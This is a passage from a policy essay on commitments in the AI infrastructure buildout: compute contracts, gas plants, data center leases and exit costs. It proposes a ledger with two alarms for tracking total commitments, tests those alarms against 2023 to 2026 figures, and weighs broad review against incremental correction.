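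| Computing for OpenAI and Anthropic | $730 billion and $901 billion, partly until 2045 | From 90 days' rent to nearly the full price; the labs, then suppliers and lenders | Company boards: will we have enough computing? | Anthropic published its own; most of OpenAI's exit terms are secret |
| Memory chips | About half of available supply, often until 2030 | Minimum payments; the buyers | Chip makers and customers: is a long contract worth it? | Market analysts, roughly |
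| Gas plants in Louisiana | $3.2 billion for three plants, $12.9 billion for seven more; about 30 years | Meta until 2041, other customers afterward | State commissioners: are these plants in the public interest? | Nobody, at the first vote |
| PJM's grid | About $16 billion a year for capacity; power lines last decades | Small for developers, large for customers | PJM: how much power will the region need? | PJM, but some of the demand may never appear |
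| National plans | No American target; €30 billion in the EU, about €2 billion of it firm | Low so far; taxpayers | Presidents and ministers: how do we lead or catch up? | Nobody in the United States; the EU for its own program |
| State tax breaks and local votes | $1.9 billion a year in Virginia; 41 local measures | Usually low; taxpayers and towns | Legislators and voters: do we want data centers here? | Virginia for its tax break; nobody for the refusals |
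| Central banks | More than $3 trillion of promises by seven companies | Shareholders and lenders | Central bankers: could the financial system survive a failure? | The Fed, for those seven |
| Environmental law | One project or program at a time | Developers, if a review stops them | Agencies: what harm would this action do? | Agencies, but only when someone proposes the whole |

Leaving a commitment costs least where a government has only made a rule, and most where someone has built an asset with one use, such as a gas plant. Who pays depends largely on whether the asset or the contract lasts longer. Entergy's gas plants will outlast its contract with Meta, so the utility's other customers bear the risk after 2041. Microsoft bears the risk in its nuclear contract, which will last longer than its chips.

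Nobody had a complete total, but the reasons differed and call for different remedies. OpenAI's exit terms are secret, which disclosure would fix. When Louisiana's commissioners first voted, seven of the ten plants were not yet before them, so they needed the company's plans more than its contracts. PJM had a total but couldn't tell real projects from duplicates. In Washington, the figures were public, but nobody was responsible for adding them up.

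Almost every case involved a commitment of capacity, but very few tied that capacity to particular uses. New York exempted data centers for research and medicine from its pause, and the EU wants researchers and start-ups to get computing time at its gigafactories. No contract in the eight cases settled what kind of AI the developers would pursue. Trump's repeal of Biden's safety-testing order probably influenced that choice more directly than any of the purchases did.

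In *AI First*, Yau, Haugen and colleagues attribute the buildout to political decisions about subsidies, taxes and deregulation, and reject the idea that it came about without anyone choosing it. They calculate that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet avoided $50 billion of federal taxes in 2025 alone. If they are right, officials knew roughly where their policies were leading, and a better count would change little. Governments did help at many points, but the measures on their list come from different agencies and decades, so the list also fits aggregation. One way to separate the two explanations would be to present Congress with both the total and a smaller alternative. If Congress chose the total, that would indicate that ignorance had not been the problem.

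### Whether chips decide what kind of AI gets built

The contracts might still settle the direction of AI indirectly, by making the machines that suit one kind of AI widespread. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often win because they fit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Her main example is the neural network, the basis of today's AI. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors work through instructions largely one at a time, while neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Progress came when researchers began using graphics chips, or GPUs, designed for video games and films. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two such cores and four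 GPUs.

GPUs revived neural networks, but they can hold back ideas that run poorly on them. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays off only if it is used for more than three years. Chip designers therefore optimize for models that already have customers.

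*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how this reinforces itself for the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Transformers train efficiently on GPUs, so they attract more experiments, better tools and more money, and eventually look inevitable. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that specialized chips could lead developers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it. Neither work shows that the neglected designs are better, and *The Giant Hippocampus* states this explicitly.

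Take-or-pay contracts could strengthen the effect. Suppose one method needs $1 billion of computing, and another needs $200 million of computing plus $500 million of new research. A lab that has to buy its computing saves $300 million by choosing the second. A lab that already owes rent on idle chips can use the first at no extra cost, while the second still costs it $500 million. This holds only if the chips would otherwise sit idle. Anthropic was so short of computing in 2026 that any chip it freed had another use, so it had good reason to prefer a method that needed less. The incentive to choose computing-heavy methods would be strongest after a slump, when labs had more chips than their customers needed.

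The claim that capacity fixes direction is weakest on how the capacity is used, because the same data center can run a chatbot, a drug-discovery program or an advertising system. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, and that the leading labs use less than half of this capacity. Epoch expects that OpenAI and Anthropic may quickly increase their share.

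Whether these investments decide what kind of AI gets built depends on which chips companies buy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that GPUs remain the default for training and for flexible work, while custom chips suit high-volume services that rarely change. Buying GPUs therefore leaves more options open than buying custom chips. Researchers can also adapt new ideas to existing hardware. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a design called SEAD, in which each part of the network computes from its neighbors. Its creators hope for different hardware in future, but they arranged the training to run well on GPUs. This example supports both sides, because the new design could use the chips everyone already had, but its training was adapted to them.

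Algorithms can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges researchers to write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before that hardware is widely available, which would give manufacturers a market. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) argues that hardware and algorithms shape each other, and that specialized parts can work within flexible systems if engineers keep them modular. The chips also need replacing within about six years, though habits and software may last longer. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) expects new path dependencies as AI systems take over more software production.

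So the buildout probably tilts research toward methods that need a lot of matrix multiplication, and each new generation of chips can continue or change that tilt. But this research is about technical designs, and most people care more about whether developers build narrow tools or autonomous agents and how carefully they test them. The same GPUs can serve either choice.

### The tyranny of small steps

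If the commitments mainly decide capacity, a scan should start by watching capacity. A case from Sweden shows how a watcher can miss changes in it. The city of Helsingborg filters its drinking water through the 520-hectare Örby gravel field, and it can't restore gravel that has been built on. The city's planning office protects the field in a master plan, which it reviews about every four years, but the plan doesn't bind the office that grants building permits. *The Tyranny of Small Steps* (Haraldsson, Sverdrup and colleagues, 2005) reports that construction had taken about 70 hectares, or 13.5 percent of the field, since the 1950s.

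Their model divides the field into a core zone *C*, which planners mean to protect, a tolerance zone *T* at the edge, where small changes go unnoticed, and an encroached zone *E*, which is already lost. The field has a fixed size, so *C* + *T* + *E* is constant. The planners notice only projects larger than some detection limit. They stop a large housing development but not a house for a farmer's daughter next to her father's, and the plot for that house moves from *T* to *E*. At the next review, the planners accept the new boundary and mark out a new tolerance zone inside it, on land taken from the core. *T* therefore stays about the same size, and the core loses the land that the encroached zone gains.

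Suppose a field has 500 hectares, and builders take 1 percent of the remaining land between one review and the next. Planners who compare each map only with the previous one never see a loss of more than 1 percent. But after 50 reviews, 500 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 303 hectares are left, a loss of almost 40 percent. If the planners had compared each map with the first one and set an alarm for a 5 percent loss, it would have sounded at the sixth review.

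The model contains a reinforcing feedback loop. When a permit meets no objection, officials grant the next one more readily, so building leads to more permits and more building. In a simulation of the next 100 years, this loop speeds up the loss of the field and would eventually use it up. To counter this, Haraldsson and colleagues propose "system vigilance", a balancing loop in which planners watch more closely as the field shrinks. This lowers the detection limit and slows the loss.

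The close match between their simulation and the field's history is weaker evidence for the model than they think. They chose the rate at which building attempts succeeded, 31 percent before 1974 and 15 percent afterward, to reproduce that history, and they acknowledge that the 1 percent tolerance zone is arbitrary.

The model fits AI only partly. Helsingborg had a plan and an office that wanted to keep the field, whereas no government has said how much AI infrastructure would be too much. The steps in AI aren't small, since OpenAI's contract with Oracle was worth about $300 billion and was widely reported. Spending on chips is also less permanent than laying gravel, because chips get replaced.

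The moving boundary does apply here. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $154 billion in 2023. It rose by 56 percent to $241 billion in 2024, by 73 percent to $416 billion in 2025, and by 87 percent to $777 billion in 2026. A scan that flagged spending only when it doubled from one year to the next would have flagged nothing, although spending grew fivefold in three years.

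### A ledger with two alarms

A government office or research institute could scan for such totals with a single ledger. Each entry would list a commitment's dollars, gigawatts and years, and how far it has progressed from announcement to built asset. Dollars show who could lose money, gigawatts are harder to double-count than dollars, and years show how long the choice lasts. The task is smaller than Lindblom would have feared because there are few major companies to cover. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

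The office must avoid counting one data center several times. Suppose a lab promises a cloud company $10 billion for computing, and the cloud company promises $3 billion to a landlord and $6 billion to a chip maker. The ledger should record all three promises, because each shows who is exposed, but only the last two should count toward the total, which is $9 billion.

Next, the office discounts each promise according to how firmly it binds the buyer. The simplest rule is to count only what the buyer would still owe if it withdrew from the deal today.

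| Commitment | Face value | Amount counted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's minimum purchases from Google | $121.3 billion | $121.3 billion | Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the computing |
| Anthropic's servers from SpaceX | $45 billion | $3.75 billion | Either side can leave with 90 days' notice |
| OpenAI's contract with Oracle | About $300 billion | $0 to $300 billion | The exit terms are undisclosed |
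| Nvidia's 2025 letter of intent with OpenAI | Up to $100 billion | $0 | The letter wasn't binding |

These four have a face value of about $566 billion but count for between $125 billion and $425 billion. The width of that range shows how much depends on one secret contract. Letters and announcements should stay in the ledger, even though they count for zero, because a utility may build a power plant in response to one.

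Discounting non-binding commitments would have prevented a mistake in 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Microsoft took more than 60 percent of newly leased data center capacity between early 2023 and mid-2024, and reserved much more with non-binding letters. It then stopped signing new leases. A ledger that counted the letters at full value would have greatly overstated Microsoft's commitment, because Microsoft could drop them without paying anything.

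One alarm would sound when the total passed a set multiple of its level in a fixed starting year. The other would sound when exit costs passed a set amount, because a decision gets harder to reverse as they rise, even if nobody signs a larger contract. It has to sound before finishing becomes a better choice than stopping, which had already happened with the half-paid project in the earlier example. Neither alarm should depend on a single project. A rule that singled out large contracts would encourage companies to split them, and it would miss fifty medium-sized ones.

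After every alarm, and at least once a year, someone would have to answer two questions. Would we approve the whole commitment if it were proposed today and nothing had been spent? Given what has been spent, should we continue? If the first answer is no and the second is yes, exit costs have become the reason to continue, and the most useful decision left is whether to approve the next part.

The last step is to name who must respond, because a research institute could keep the ledger and issue the alerts but could not require anyone to reply. In the United States, a congressional committee could have 90 days to say publicly, with reasons, whether it accepts the total, wants to change a rule, or declines to decide. In the EU, national ministers could do the same. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, also wants governments to anticipate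 problems before they become embedded in infrastructure, but the framework is conceptual and includes no measurements or thresholds.

### What the alarms would have done from 2023 to 2026

Suppose an office had opened its ledger at the start of 2024, using only public figures and 2023 as its baseline. For spending and gigawatts, it would have set a low threshold at one and a half times the 2023 level and a high one at three times. For exit costs, the best public stand-in is the value of leases that companies have signed but not yet begun, with thresholds of $500 billion and $1 trillion.

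| Measure | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly capital spending ($154 billion in 2023) | $231 billion, passed by early 2025 | $462 billion, passed by the end of April 2026 |
| Data center leasing in a year (5 gigawatts in 2023) | 7.5 gigawatts, passed by autumn 2025 | 15 gigawatts, probably passed by early 2026 |
| Leases not yet begun | $500 billion, passed by February 2026 | $1 trillion, passed by early August 2026 |

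The first alarm would have been triggered when the companies published their 2024 results. They were planning further increases at about the same time. *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* reports that Alphabet planned to raise spending from $52.5 billion to $75 billion in 2025, and Meta from $39.2 billion to $65 billion. The high spending alarm depends on quarterly figures. Goldman (2026) reported on April 30 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were spending more than $130 billion in a single quarter, a rate of over $520 billion a year even without Oracle. An office that waited for the full-year 2026 accounts would not have received this alarm until 2027.

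The leasing figures come from the investment bank TD Cowen. According to CRE Daily's *Hyperscale Leasing Boom Drives Record Data Center Growth*, companies leased 7.4 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2025, more than in all of 2024. That brought the year's total to 11.3 gigawatts, with another 10.2 under discussion for the fourth quarter. If companies leased a little over a third of that additional capacity by the end of the year, the total passed 15 gigawatts.

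Fortune (2026) reported in February that Moody's had counted $662 billion in unstarted leases. Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026) followed in March, and Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) put the total at $1.09 trillion in August. A careful reader of company filings might have raised the low alarm sooner, since Alphabet's unstarted leases alone rose from $23.9 billion to $42.6 billion in one quarter of 2025.

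The Federal Reserve first published a total for such commitments on November 13, 2026. With the low thresholds, the spending alarm would have come about 21 months earlier and the lease alarm almost nine months earlier. With the high thresholds, the lead would have been about six months for spending and about three for leases. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), which has a box on the debt financing of AI, also dates from November. According to a horizon scan by Shaping Tomorrow, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had warned in May that AI companies were turning to private lenders, but the lending total it gave was for all private credit.

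The scan does less well against another official figure. By the end of 2025, Fed economists had estimated total data center investment in a staff paper. The low spending alarm goes off less than a year before that paper, and the high one goes off months after it.

The usefulness of an early warning depends on what is still undecided. In early 2025, OpenAI had not signed its Oracle contract, Louisiana had not approved any of Meta's gas plants, and Micron had no five-year memory agreements. By the end of April 2026, all of this had changed, although Entergy's seven further plants still needed a vote. The low thresholds would therefore have given a far more useful warning, provided people believed it.

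### How such a scan could fail

There was good reason not to believe them. The test above starts in 2023 because we now know what came next. Suppose the office had started in 2020, when the same companies spent $97 billion. Its low alarm would have sounded in early 2023, based on spending of $159 billion in 2022, most of it before ChatGPT was released. Spending then fell slightly in 2023, and after that false alarm officials might well have ignored the next one. The high alarm would have avoided this mistake, but it would have sounded in early 2026, after many of the large commitments. An office has to choose between these errors by deciding which does more harm. Because a false alarm takes a committee a few weeks to investigate, while missing a real one can lead to decades of payments, I expect a sensible office would accept several false alarms for each real one.

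Secret contracts are harder to deal with. GlobeSt (2026) describes how Meta and Oracle build data centers through separate companies, funded mostly by outside investors, to keep the projects further from their own accounts. Lichtenberg reports that the Fed put public debt tied to advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion but said that private loans made the full amount harder to measure. Measuring commitments in gigawatts helps, because a company can hide a loan more easily than a building that needs a grid connection. A government could also require the largest companies to report their exit terms confidentially, and then publish only the total.

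Companies that knew the thresholds could time or structure their deals to stay below them. A company might sign a letter of intent in November and turn it into a contract in January, after the annual review. It might also replace a 15-year lease with a four-year lease and a guarantee of the building's value, as Meta did in Louisiana for other reasons. Counting guarantees at their maximum and using a rolling 12-month total would remove most of the benefit. An alarm on the companies' combined total also gives each company less to gain by delaying, but because five companies hold most of the capacity, one very large deal could still determine whether the total crosses the threshold.

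The scan could also lead its users to mistake one company's retreat for a drop in total investment. Other companies kept leasing after Microsoft's freeze, which some people took as the end of the boom. When Oracle pulled back from expanding the Abilene campus, Microsoft and Meta began talks to take the space, according to Particle News.

The most likely failure is that the alarm works but nobody acts on it. The information was never very scarce. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* is part of a yearly tally of cloud companies' capital spending published since 2016. The Fed published its $3 trillion figure but had no mandate to ask whether the buildout was too large. A duty to reply would at least identify who made the decision, but a committee can meet that duty with a paragraph saying it has noted the figures.

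### The case for correcting mistakes one at a time

A follower of Lindblom would say that this is the wrong thing to build. Legislators who disagree about what AI is for will not agree on the right total, and giving them a single number encourages them to argue about it. Meanwhile, people with narrower jobs have already corrected a good deal without needing a view on the future of AI. Ohio's regulators made data centers pay for most of the power they reserve, and requests fell by more than half. Virginia made operators report their spending, and five years later its legislators taxed data centers' electricity.

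This is a serious argument, and it depends on whether corrections arrive faster than commitments. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If a regulator takes three months to fix a bad rule, the computing power sold grows by about a quarter. If it takes 18 months, the computing power sold quadruples. A late correction may not matter much for chips, because they become obsolete, but customers will still be paying decades later for a gas plant that a commission approved under the bad rule.

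Evidence could favor either approach. Repeated correction is working if later contracts have better terms than earlier ones, if other states copy the improvements, and if refused projects don't reopen across the border. A broad review is worth doing if it changes what officials approve. The statewide studies in New York and Wisconsin will test this, and if they end in reports that nobody uses, Lindblom's doubts will look justified.

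Louisiana offers an earlier test. In the first case, the commissioners saw two weak points, the fixed termination fee and the years after Meta's contract ends. An incrementalist would expect them to fix both in the second case, but so far they have moved faster and asked for less information. They are due to vote on the seven new plants on December 16.
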